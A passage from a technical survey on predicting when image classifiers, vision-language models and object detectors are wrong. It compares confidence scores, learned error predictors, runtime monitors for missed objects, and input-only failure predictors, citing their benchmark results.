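| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 92.1% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 86.3% | 72.0% | 73.7% |
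| CamVid road scenes, per pixel | 84.4% | 85.0% | 48.5% | 50.5% |

ConfidNet was ahead in every row, but its AUROC was never more than 0.7 points higher. The large gains in AUPR were on MNIST, where errors are so rare that a few of them near the top of the list of alarms raise AUPR a lot.

Rare errors are also the main difficulty in training such a predictor. A network that has nearly memorized its training images makes few mistakes on them for ConfidNet to learn from. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the data instead, the AUPR for the simpler MNIST network fell to 33.4%, below that of the plain MSP. The small held-out set also contained too few errors. Training on held-out images helped only on CIFAR-100, by 0.2 points, where accuracy was 96% on training images and 66% on held-out ones.

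The original ConfidNet experiments did not include distribution shift. The later FD-Shifts benchmark did, and ConfidNet had no consistent advantage over the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on either familiar or shifted images.

### Correcting the MSP or the logits

*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) describes RED, a method that keeps the MSP and learns a correction to it. The residual is the target, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, minus the MSP. A correct answer with an MSP of 0.8 has a residual of 0.2, and an error with an MSP of 0.9 has a residual of −0.9. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new case from similar known cases, learns these residuals from the inputs and the softmax outputs. RED adds the predicted residual to the MSP to get the new score.

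RED needs labelled answers, including some errors, but no repeated runs of the base network. Qiu and Miikkulainen tested it mainly on 125 small data sets, where it compared well with other error detectors. The Gaussian process also gives a variance, which tends to be high for inputs unlike its training data. They used this variance to help recognize out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs. That is a different task from ranking such inputs by how likely the network is to get them wrong, so the result is only indirect evidence that RED would keep its advantage under shift.

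A simpler correction uses nothing but the logits. Cattelan and Silva (2024), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, start from the observation that many image classifiers rank their own errors much worse than their accuracy would lead one to expect. They divide the logits by a measure of their overall size, the p-norm, and take the largest result as the confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\lVert z \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert z \rVert_p = \left( |z_1|^p + \dots + |z_K|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

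The division removes differences in the overall scale of the logits between inputs, but it can't recover information that the logits lack. It requires labelled images only to choose p, and it adds negligible computation. In tests on 84 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it fixed the unusually poor rankings, and the improvement held under distribution shift. Afterwards, how well a classifier's score separated its errors from its correct predictions depended almost entirely on the classifier's accuracy.

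### CANARY: looking at the features the MSP leaves out

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, tries to recover some of that information from the features. Earlier attempts often failed. Trust Score, for example, compares an image's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest example of any other class. In tests by Corbière and colleagues, Trust Score beat the MSP on the simpler MNIST network, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 88.5%, three points below the MSP's.

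Shin and Kim argue that most such distances measure how well the classes are separated, which the MSP already reflects. To test this, they measured a feature-space distance to images of the predicted class instead of to all training images. This change improved AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with the MSP. *ShiftGuard* also found that a feature score can be informative by itself but add almost nothing in combination.

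CANARY therefore uses principal component analysis to find the 512 directions along which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them from the features. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual of 256 numbers per image. The method stores the residuals of all correctly classified training images, grouped by class. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th nearest stored residual in the predicted class. A large distance means the image is unusual for that class in ways the MSP does not reflect.

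The distance and the MSP are on different scales, so CANARY converts each to a percentile among correctly classified validation images, with high values for typical images. If s_m is the percentile for the MSP and s_r the one for the residual, the final score is

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

The weight w comes from labelled, unshifted validation images. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 in the main experiments, so the MSP always had most of the weight. Suppose an image is at the 50th percentile on both signals, and its residual then drops to the 1st percentile. With w = 0.95, this lowers the combined score as much as a drop in the MSP from the 50th percentile to the 41st would. With w = 0.70, it lowers the score as much as a drop in the MSP to the 9th percentile would.

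Shin and Kim tested CANARY on ImageNet networks under 77 kinds of shift, 75 of which were artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. The other two were ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as drawings, sculptures and other renditions. They ran a separate test on ObjectNet, an independently collected set of object photographs. The gains below are in AUROC points over the MSP.

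| Network | AUROC of MSP, unshifted images | Weight on MSP | Average gain, 77 shifts | Gain, ImageNet-A | Gain, ImageNet-R | Gain, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Swin-B | 86.1% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.56 | 2.80 | 1.74 |

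The average gain is below one point for every network, but it is larger for networks with a worse MSP, a pattern Shin and Kim call the headroom law. To test whether differences in architecture alone explain this, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in fine-tuning. The version with an MSP AUROC of 87.8% gained 0.08 points, and the one with 86.5% gained 0.42. This supports the pattern, but fine-tuning also changes the features, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of MSP quality.

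CANARY's strongest result is that it almost never does worse than the MSP. Across five networks and 77 shifts, its AUROC was at least as high in 379 of 385 cases, and the largest loss was 0.02 points. These cases are far from independent, because most use corrupted versions of the same photographs. On CIFAR-100 with corruptions, the average gains were also small, at 0.45 and 0.11 points for two networks.

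Some rival scores did better than CANARY on ImageNet-R, where CANARY's gains were largest. One of them, fDBD, which is based on distance to the decision boundaries, beat CANARY on all five networks, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. But fDBD was worse than the MSP on average, and in its worst case it lost 6.6 points. A designer who knows that the system will process drawings and renditions might prefer fDBD, but CANARY is safer when the shift is unknown.

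CANARY needs no training or repeated runs, and it added only about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. It needs access to the network's features and, for ImageNet with ViT-B/16, about 0.6 GB of stored residuals. It can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class in both the residual and the main directions.

### Checking whether the answer survives a small change

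Kalita and Singh tested another score, consistency, which measures how stable a prediction is when the image is slightly altered. It requires running the network seven times per image, once on the original and once for each of six mild alterations: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. The score gives equal weight to the share of alterations that leave the predicted label the same and to how little the confidence changes.

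Kalita and Singh use an inequality to explain why the score did worse than the MSP on unshifted images. For the label to flip, the top logit has to fall and a rival has to rise until the margin between them is gone. If the top logit falls by a and the rival rises by b, then a + b must be at least as large as the margin. Since a + b is never more than √2 times the length of the whole change in the logits, a flip requires

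$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \Delta z \rVert$$

where Δz is the change in the logits. With a margin of 3, for example, the logits have to move by at least 2.12. The first run already gives the margin. The altered copies can therefore add information only if the logits of wrong answers move more than those of correct answers with the same margin. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found that they hardly do: within groups, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 51.5%.

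The method failed on confident errors in particular. Among natural answers with an MSP of at least 0.90, label stability alone had an AUROC of 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The full consistency score reached 69.2%, which was still below the plain margin's 77.3%.

A network's wrong answers can be stable, meaning that they stay the same under small changes. In one set of retinal scans, only 8% of the training images showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, but the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. One network recognized just 12% of the drusen images, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network recognized only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its answers on these classes stayed the same under 82% of the small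 changes.

Consistency does add information when something has distorted the logits. Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A model that combined consistency with confidence gained 13 points of AUROC on noisy images, but only when Kalita and Singh fitted it to labelled examples of the same type of noise. It gained 6.7 points when fitted to other types of noise, 0.9 when fitted to clean images, and 0.2 when fitted to every kind of corruption except noise. On blurred images, a model fitted to the other kinds of corruption did 4.6 points worse than confidence alone. The extra runs are therefore unlikely to help much unless the designer has seen and labelled examples of the relevant shift.

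The other exception is adversarial images. For changes of at most 2/255 per pixel, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for the MSP. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by searching for wrong answers that are also stable. At 4/255, this attack reduced the AUROC to 9% but changed the network's answer in only 6% of cases, down from 98%. Kalita and Singh tried only one such attack, and a better one might avoid this trade-off.

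### Vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with short texts, for example "a photo of a dog". One network turns the image into a vector, another turns each text into a vector, and a softmax over the similarities between the image and the texts gives a probability for each text. The highest probability, called maximum concept matching (MCM), is the equivalent of the MSP.

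*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) compared MCM with several alternatives on 13 image collections, where CLIP classified 62.7% of images correctly on average. MCM had an average AUROC of 81.8%. Doctor, which uses all the softmax outputs, had 81.6%. Rel-U, which also learns how the classes relate to one another, had 80.7%, although it did slightly better than MCM on the other measure, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. Using the same outputs in more elaborate ways therefore brought no clear gain, as with ordinary classifiers.

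Lafon and colleagues' method, ViLU, learns from labelled errors. A small network uses three vectors to estimate the probability of an error: CLIP's vector for the image, its vector for the text it chose, and a weighted mixture of its vectors for all candidate texts. An attention layer, trained together with the small network, computes the mixture with weights that depend on the image. ViLU therefore needs labelled data to train the network and the attention layer, but no further runs of CLIP.

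On ImageNet, ViLU reached an AUROC of 89.5%, compared with 80.8% for MCM. A version that used only the image vector reached 78.7%, less than MCM. Adding the vector for the text CLIP chose raised this to 88.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from giving the predictor CLIP's answer as input. ViLU beat MCM on all 13 collections, and 2.5% of the ImageNet training data was enough to do so.

Lafon and colleagues found that training on a right-or-wrong label worked better than training to predict the size of the loss. On ImageNet, the AUROCs were 88.6% and 84.8% respectively before they reweighted the two classes. Corbière and colleagues had found the reverse on CIFAR-10, where training on the right-or-wrong label gave a lower AUPR than training on the true class probability. The number of errors available for training may explain the difference. CLIP makes many, whereas a classifier that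 has fitted its training set makes few, and a graded target then provides more information per image.

ViLU's large gains depend on labelled images from the same collection as the test. Averaged over the 13 collections, its false-positive rate was 40.7 points below MCM's 70.6%. Lafon and colleagues also trained it on CC12M, a large set of web images with captions, and applied it to 12 other collections without further training. The average rate was then 68.6%, against 70.5% for MCM. By their own figures, ViLU did worse than MCM on four of the 12 (CIFAR-10, food, textures and cars), although they write that it outperformed MCM on all of them. For cars the rate rose from 73.4% to 84.1%. A team without labelled images from its own task would gain little on average from ViLU, and might do better to keep using CLIP's own confidence.

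## Confidence scores of object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, so one score can apply to the whole output. An object detector may report many boxes or none, and each box has its own position, class and confidence. If the detector misses an object entirely, that object has no box and therefore no score.

### From candidate boxes to reported boxes

Detectors generate far more candidate boxes than they output. YOLOv8, a widely used detector, divides a 640 × 640 pixel image into grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, for small, medium and large objects. It predicts one candidate box per cell, 8,400 in total. One branch of the network estimates the four edges of each box, and another scores the box for every class. Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its edges.

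The confidence of a box is usually its highest class score. Faster R-CNN applies a softmax to the classes plus an extra "background" class, so a region without an object can get a low score for every real class. YOLOv8 instead converts each class score separately to a number between 0 and 1, so the results need not sum to 1. In both designs, the confidence comes from the branch that assigns the class, not the one that places the box.

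The detector then discards most of its candidates. It first drops every box below a confidence threshold. It then removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes all others of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that are left.

Both steps can cause errors. An object is missing from the output if its best candidate scores just below the threshold. If two pedestrians stand close together, the detector may delete the box for one of them as a duplicate. When several boxes surround the same object, the detector keeps the one with the highest class score, which is not necessarily the best-positioned one.

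### Overlap and the four kinds of error

To decide whether a box is correct, researchers compare it with a box that a person has drawn around the true object. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

A reported box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true object reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Dario and colleagues use 0.7 for the runway detector in their landing experiment, because an aircraft needs a more precise position.

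Suppose a street image contains a parked car, a pedestrian and a cyclist half hidden behind the car. The car's true box is 200 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 18,000 square pixels and the union 22,000, so the IoU is 0.82. The pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 16 pixels too far to one side. The overlap is 2,400 square pixels and the union 5,600, so the IoU is 0.43. The detector also reports a second pedestrian, which is a figure on a poster, and draws no box around the cyclist.

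| Reported box | Confidence | IoU with a true object | Result at a limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.92 | 0.82 | Correct |
| Pedestrian | 0.81 | 0.43 | Badly placed box |
| Pedestrian (poster) | 0.55 | 0 | False alarm |
| None (cyclist) | None | None | Missed object |

The fourth kind of error is a wrong class, which would have occurred if the detector had labelled the car as a truck. A badly placed box usually counts as both a false positive and a miss of the object it should have matched. This image therefore has one correct box, two false positives and two missed objects, so precision and recall are both one third.

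Confidence ranks the three reported boxes perfectly, since the correct one has the highest score. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would remove both false boxes and bring precision to 100%. Recall would stay at one third, because a higher threshold can only remove boxes. A lower threshold would detect the cyclist only if the network had produced a low-scoring candidate in the right place, and it might also add more false boxes.

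### Confidence and the errors in reported boxes

How much a false box matters compared with a missed object depends on the use. A detector of edible mushrooms, for example, should avoid accepting poisonous ones, even if it misses some edible ones. In *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) let the designer set a requirement, such as keeping 95% of the correct boxes, and find the threshold that removes the most false boxes while meeting it. They tested this with EfficientDet-D0, a small detector, on three collections of driving images: KITTI, the more varied BDD100K, and CODA, which contains unusual cases.

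They compared two main signals, the entropy of the class scores and an estimate of uncertainty in the box's placement. For the second, the detector learns to output each edge of the box along with how far off that edge is likely to be. Dividing this estimate by the size of the box improved it considerably, because the same shift matters more for a smaller box. In the street image, a shift of 10 pixels would leave the pedestrian's box with an IoU of 0.60 but the car's with 0.90.

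Class uncertainty was a poor guide to placement. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues raised the IoU limit, placement uncertainty became more useful relative to the class signals, because a stricter limit adds placement errors but no class errors. Classification and placement also differed within one detector, which had a class accuracy of 94% on BDD100K but an average IoU of only 68%.

The best results came from a weighted sum of the signals, with weights fitted to labelled images from each collection. When set to keep 95% of the correct boxes, it removed 72% of the false boxes on KITTI, 38% on BDD100K and 46% on CODA. Without calibration and scaling by box size, the figures were at most 15% on KITTI and 2% on BDD100K. The study counts false alarms, wrong classes and badly placed boxes together as false detections, so it gives no separate rate for each.

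With the same budget, filtering by confidence worked better on BDD100K than on KITTI. On BDD100K the threshold removed 18% of all boxes, or roughly 150 false and 30 correct ones per 1,000. On KITTI it removed 7%, or about 20 false and 50 correct ones per 1,000, because the detector made few false detections there. Each correct box removed is a new missed object, so filtering by confidence makes most sense for a detector that reports many false boxes.

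Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs per image, which raised the time per image from 35 to 190 milliseconds. When they fitted the weights, the weight for placement uncertainty from these runs was almost zero. Signals from a single run alone removed nearly as many false boxes.

Calibration is harder to define for boxes than for classes, because whether a box counts as correct depends on the IoU threshold. If 80 of 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.8 reach an IoU of 0.5 but only 60 reach 0.75, the detector is well calibrated at the lower threshold and overconfident at the higher one. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found that recalibration helped only up to a certain IoU threshold, beyond which boxes that had counted as correct during calibration became false. The expected calibration error of the unmodified detector was 2% on KITTI, 12% on BDD100K and 6% on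 CODA. These figures do not account for objects for which the detector produced no box.

A second model can also estimate directly how well a box is placed. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a method by Schubert and colleagues that uses the detector's output to predict each box's IoU and whether the box is a true detection. Like confidence, this method applies only to boxes that the detector has produced.

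### One score for the whole image

A system that decides whether to trust a detector's output for a whole image needs to combine the box scores into one score. The obvious choices are the mean, the lowest score, the highest score and the product. If the scores were calibrated and the errors independent, the product would be the probability that every reported box is correct. The next table applies all four to the detector's output for the street image and to two other outputs it might have given.

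| Reported boxes | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Product | Objects without a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 0.92, pedestrian 0.81, poster 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Car 0.92, pedestrian 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Car 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2 |

The last output misses both people, yet no other output in the table scores higher on any of the four measures. A difficult object lowers the mean, the minimum and the product if the detector finds it with low confidence, but has no effect if the detector misses it. An image without boxes has no score, so the designer has to choose a default, and an empty road gets the same default as a road full of pedestrians that the detector missed.

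Experiments confirm that these summaries can mislead. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) tried to predict which driving images a Faster R-CNN detector would handle badly. They measured its performance on each image by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall across confidence thresholds and averages the result over classes, here people and cars. They counted an image as a failure if its mAP fell below a cut-off.

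One of their predictors was the mean confidence of all boxes that scored above 0.5. On BDD100K it had an AUROC of 65% to 67%, depending on the version of the detector. On KITTI it had an AUROC of 32% to 36%, which means that the mean confidence tended to be higher on images where the detector failed than on images where it succeeded.

The number of boxes gave an even stronger result in the wrong direction. Rahman and colleagues expected crowded scenes to be difficult and treated a high count as a warning, but on KITTI this had an AUROC of 11% to 13%. Treating a low count as the warning would have given 87% to 89%, probably because a detector that misses most of the objects reports few boxes. On BDD100K, however, the same change would have given only about 63%, and a designer would need labelled images to know whether a high or a low count should be the warning.

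The highest box score does no better on lidar data, in which a laser scanner records the surroundings as a cloud of points. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used this score to predict whether a lidar detector had missed a road user, with an AUROC of 43.6%, or 42.3% when they averaged the score over four successive frames. Their explanation is that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, and the highest score is likely to be higher when there are more boxes.

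These tests cover only simple summaries. A model fitted to the count, mean score, lowest score and box sizes together might do much better, but it would still have to infer missed objects from the boxes around them.

### Monitors for missed objects

If a detector draws no box around an object, its internal layers, another detector's output or the image itself may still contain evidence of the object. Monitors for missed objects use one or more of these sources.

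An early paper on traffic signs, *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019), first checked whether lowering the detector's confidence threshold would be enough to find the signs it missed. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the signs in a Belgian data set in normal weather, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. To bring the miss rate back to 25% in rain or fog, the system would have had to accept every candidate box, including all the false ones.

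They found that some of the detector's internal feature maps often still respond strongly at the location of a missed sign. Their monitor works as follows:

1. It finds the regions of one feature map with a strong response but no reported box.
2. For each region, it collects the strongest response in each of 4,640 channels from 33 layers of the detector.
3. A small classifier, trained on known misses, decides from these numbers whether the region contains a missed sign.

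At a recall of 80%, the monitor's alarms had a precision of 90.0% in normal weather, 89.1% in rain and 76.5% in fog. One competing method, an image classifier trained to spot missed signs among the detector's rejected candidate boxes, reached 49.0% in normal weather and 26.0% in fog. Another, which used the uncertainty of a separate sign classifier, reached only 28.9% in normal weather. The monitor's recall is somewhat overstated, because it counts only regions where the feature map responded and so leaves out missed signs that produced no strong response anywhere.

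A monitor can also work without using the detector's internal layers. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, compare the boxes of a person detector with those of a second detector that looks for heads, hands, legs and other body parts. A body part outside every person box suggests a missed person. In 3,221 of 11,691 images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, their YOLOX person detector missed at least one person. The body-part check flagged 1,283 of these images (40%) and raised 228 false alarms.

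A second person detector flagged only 646 of the 3,221 images. The gap was larger with Cascade R-CNN, a different design, where the second person detector flagged 3% of the images with a miss and the body-part detector flagged 42%. Two detectors trained on the same task probably overlook many of the same people, so the second one adds little. Schwaiger and colleagues also trained a YOLOX detector on persons and body parts together. It flagged 45% of the images where it had misses, without a second network.

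The same check was much weaker at finding false alarms, which it flags when a person box contains no body parts. On COCO, the separate body-part detector flagged 9% to 21% of the images that contained a false person box.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes KGFP, a monitor that combines internal features from three levels of the YOLOv8 detector with a summary of the whole image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels. An image counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses at least one person, where a detection needs a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.5. Two small networks convert the YOLOv8 features and the DINO summary into vectors of 64 numbers each. KGFP is trained so that the two vectors point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones.

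KGFP accepts an image if the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is above 0.843 (an angle of less than about 33 degrees), and otherwise raises an alarm. Two random 64-dimensional vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so KGFP raises an alarm by default when the input is meaningless. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that KGFP would wrongly reject 5% of the safe images in a validation set.

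YOLOv8 detected 64.3% of all people in 2,693 COCO test images, and 84.5% of those in the images KGFP accepted. KGFP separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 92.9%, while three detectors of unfamiliar inputs that used YOLOv8's features reached only 52% to 54%. KGFP was trained on labelled failures, whereas the other three were fitted only to safe images, so the comparison mostly shows the value of failure labels.

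The recall of 84.5% covers only the people in images that KGFP accepts. Suppose a detector finds the only person in each of 60 images and two of the four people in each of 40 others. Its recall is 140 out of 220, or 64%. A gate that accepts only the first group raises recall to 100%, but those images contain just 27% of the people, and the fallback must handle the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images KGFP accepts, so its practical value is hard to judge.

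They also did not test box confidence as an alternative predictor. They count a person as missed even if YOLOv8 detected that person with a confidence just below 0.5, so the highest score among the discarded boxes might have predicted many of the failures with no extra computation.

KGFP is less effective on unfamiliar kinds of images. On COCO-O, which contains cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, it raised average recall from 29.1% to 34.2%. Recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4% for bad weather but only from 9.5% to 11.9% for tattoos. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which mentions a recall of 85% on new domains too.

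A monitor called TRIM adds information from earlier frames. Yatbaz and colleagues apply it to CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on the driving data set nuScenes. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. TRIM summarizes each of 384 channels in the detector's early and middle layers with five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network takes these summaries for four frames spanning 1.5 seconds as input.

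TRIM had an AUROC of 70.4%, compared with 68.6% for a version that used only the current frame. The best version adds little computation, since its final network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but it is far from accurate enough to raise alarms alone. To catch 80% of the error frames, it would also flag 50% of the frames without errors. On the test set, which has 918 error frames among 6,019, that would mean about 730 correct alarms and 2,560 false ones. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend it as one signal among several.

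All of these monitors require running the detector. The traffic-sign alarm and KGFP use its internal features, and the body-part check uses its finished boxes. TRIM uses only early and middle layers, so it could in principle warn before the detector has finished, but only after the laser data has passed through much of the network. KGFP and the two-detector version of the body-part check also require a second large network.

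### Image-only predictors against the detector's own signals

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues on failed driving images also included predictors that don't use the detector's output. These extracted features from the image with general image networks, trained on either ImageNet objects or Places365 scenes. A small classifier then learned from labelled examples to predict which images the detector would fail on. For comparison, Rahman and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on features from the last layer of the detector's backbone, the part that processes the image before the detector places any boxes.

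The next table gives the AUROC for each predictor. The number after the data sets is the depth of the detector's backbone, ResNet-18 or ResNet-50. Where two data sets appear, the detector and the predictors were trained on the first and tested on the second.

| Data and backbone | Mean box confidence | Image only, ImageNet | Image only, Places365 | Detector's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 18 | 32.0% | 85.1% | 79.9% | 90.2% |
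| KITTI, 50 | 35.8% | 83.1% | 82.3% | 84.6% |
| BDD100K, 18 | 65.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 82.0% |
| BDD100K, 50 | 66.5% | 73.4% | 74.4% | 79.5% |
| BDD100K to KITTI, 18 | 50.7% | 62.9% | 62.4% | 69.6% |
| BDD100K to KITTI, 50 | 56.6% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| KITTI to BDD100K, 18 | 62.3% | 66.3% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| KITTI to BDD100K, 50 | 71.0% | 57.8% | 63.7% | 82.5% |

On familiar data, both image-only predictors beat mean box confidence in all four cases, by 7 to 53 points. On new data, they did better than box confidence with the smaller backbone but worse with the larger one. A predictor that has learned which images were difficult in one city or country may not recognize difficult ones elsewhere, while the boxes reflect how the detector responded to the new image. The detector's internal features did best in every row, though sometimes only narrowly.

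The image-only predictors did beat the mean confidence, but that is a weak baseline. They learned from labelled failures, whereas the mean confidence is a fixed formula. On KITTI, the reversed box count would have beaten both image-only predictors with either backbone, and with ResNet-50 it would also have beaten the detector's internal features. The image networks were ResNets, like the detector's backbone, so running one first would save much less computation than running a small predictor could.

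KGFP's experiments also include an image-only predictor, a classifier trained on the same labels but given only DINO's summary of the image. Among the images it accepted, YOLOv8 found 69.1% of the people, compared with 64.3% without a monitor and 84.5% with KGFP. The image alone therefore gave less than a quarter of the improvement that KGFP achieved by combining it with the detector's features. On bad-weather images, YOLOv8 found a slightly smaller share of the people with the image-only classifier than without a monitor, 65.2% against 66.1%.

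A much simpler image-only monitor can be nearly useless on ordinary images. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges of each image, and rejected it if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The detector made errors on 21% of the images this monitor rejected, hardly more than the 20.2% across all test images. A monitor that used the detector's last layer before the output caught about the same number of errors, but the detector had made errors on 38% of the images that monitor rejected.

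The two monitors caught largely different errors, and Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. This evidence is weak for ordinary images, because a monitor that rejected images at random would also have caught mostly different errors.

Severe corruption reversed the result. With the strongest noise, the detector failed on 82% of the images. The image-only monitor rejected all of them, while the monitor based on the detector's last layer caught only 6% of the errors. Noise that disrupts the detector can also disrupt the internal features that the second monitor uses, but it remains easy to recognize in the raw image. In dense fog, however, the detector handled 71% of the images correctly, yet the image-only monitor rejected 95% of all the images and identified the errors no better than chance.

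## Predictors that see only the input, and how they compare with confidence

The image-only predictors that Rahman and colleagues tested on driving images learned from a record of the detector's failures. The same recipe works for any system whose answers someone can check afterwards:

1. Run the base network on labelled inputs that it has not trained on.
2. Mark each input with 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, or with a graded error such as the share of mislabelled pixels.
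3. Train a second model to predict this mark from the raw input alone.
4. In use, run the second model first. If it predicts a high chance of error, send the input to the fallback, and otherwise run the base network.

The inputs in the first step have to be new to the network because, as ConfidNet's designers found, a network fails on few of its training images. Failures are scarce even on new images. A network that is right 93% of the time fails on 700 of every 10,000 labelled images, and the base network can't train on any of those 10,000.

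Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, argue that a predictor that sees only the input has several advantages over a confidence score. It gives its warning before the base network runs, so a robot can skip a badly lit video frame and wait for a better one. Skipping the run may also save computation. The predictor needs no access to the base system's inner workings, so it can be used with systems that have no softmax output, and a customer who buys a finished system can train a predictor on their own kind of images.

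### ALERT and the scores that vision systems already produce

Zhang and colleagues' predictor, ALERT, describes each image by 14 standard features, such as colour, texture, edge directions and the general layout of the scene. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, then predicts failure from these features. For graded errors, ALERT uses the regression version. Zhang and colleagues trained it on half of the images for each task, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

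ALERT was first applied to three kinds of vision system. Segmentation systems assign a label such as "tree" or "asphalt" to every pixel. Vanishing-point systems find where parallel lines in a room appear to meet, which also gives the camera's angle and focal length. The third kind predicts how memorable people will find a photograph. Some of these systems produce a score of their own that can serve as confidence.

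| Task | Images | The system's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation for a ground robot | Outdoor scenes with 8 labels | Entropy of the label probabilities, averaged over pixels |
| Segmentation of varied photographs | PASCAL VOC 2012, 20 object types and background | Average score of the chosen segments |
| Vanishing points | 301 indoor photographs | Share of lines that fit none of the three main directions |
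| Camera angle and focal length | 519 bedrooms and living rooms | None |
| Memorability | 2,222 photographs | None |

ALERT did better than chance on every task. It was compared with the system's own score only on the first three, where that score often did better. The sum of the two scores did better than either one, so the image features contained some information about errors that the system's own score lacked. ALERT was least impressive on memorability, where the base system already used many of the same features.

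Zhang and colleagues measured practical value by giving a system 1 point for a correct answer, -0.5 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. They set the standard for correctness so that 65% of the images met it. A system that always answers then earns 0.475 points per image, and a perfect failure predictor could raise this only to 0.65. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to seven times, which is impossible with these numbers, so the scoring or the share of correct answers must have been different in that test.

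The results for other penalties are more useful. If the penalty for an error is very small, the system should always answer, and if it is very large, the system should never answer, so a predictor helps only between these extremes. ALERT helped at any penalty between 0.14 and 9 points in one of six tests, but only between 0.41 and 0.67 in another.

ALERT outperformed confidence most clearly on a fourth kind of system, attribute predictors, which are classifiers that judge whether an image has a property such as "striped" or "wearing sunglasses". Designers want to use them on categories absent from their training data, for example to recognize a zebra from the description "striped, black and white, four legs". Zhang and colleagues trained one ALERT model per attribute on one group of new categories and tested it on another. ALERT predicted errors much better than the classifiers' confidence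 did on most of the four data sets, which covered animals, faces, scenes and objects.

In these tests, however, ALERT's features were the outputs of the attribute predictors, so all of the predictors had to run first. The gain therefore doesn't show that an input-only predictor can beat confidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that ALERT had no extra visual information, and they credit the gain to learning explicitly from failures. In effect, the test compared a fixed confidence formula with a model fitted to the classifiers' outputs.

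The definition of a mistake may also have put confidence at a disadvantage. An attribute predictor counts as unsure when it gives a probability between 25% and 75%, and an unsure answer never counts as a mistake. But a confidence score ranks these answers as the most suspect. If the comparison used this definition throughout, the answers that the confidence score flagged first were false alarms.

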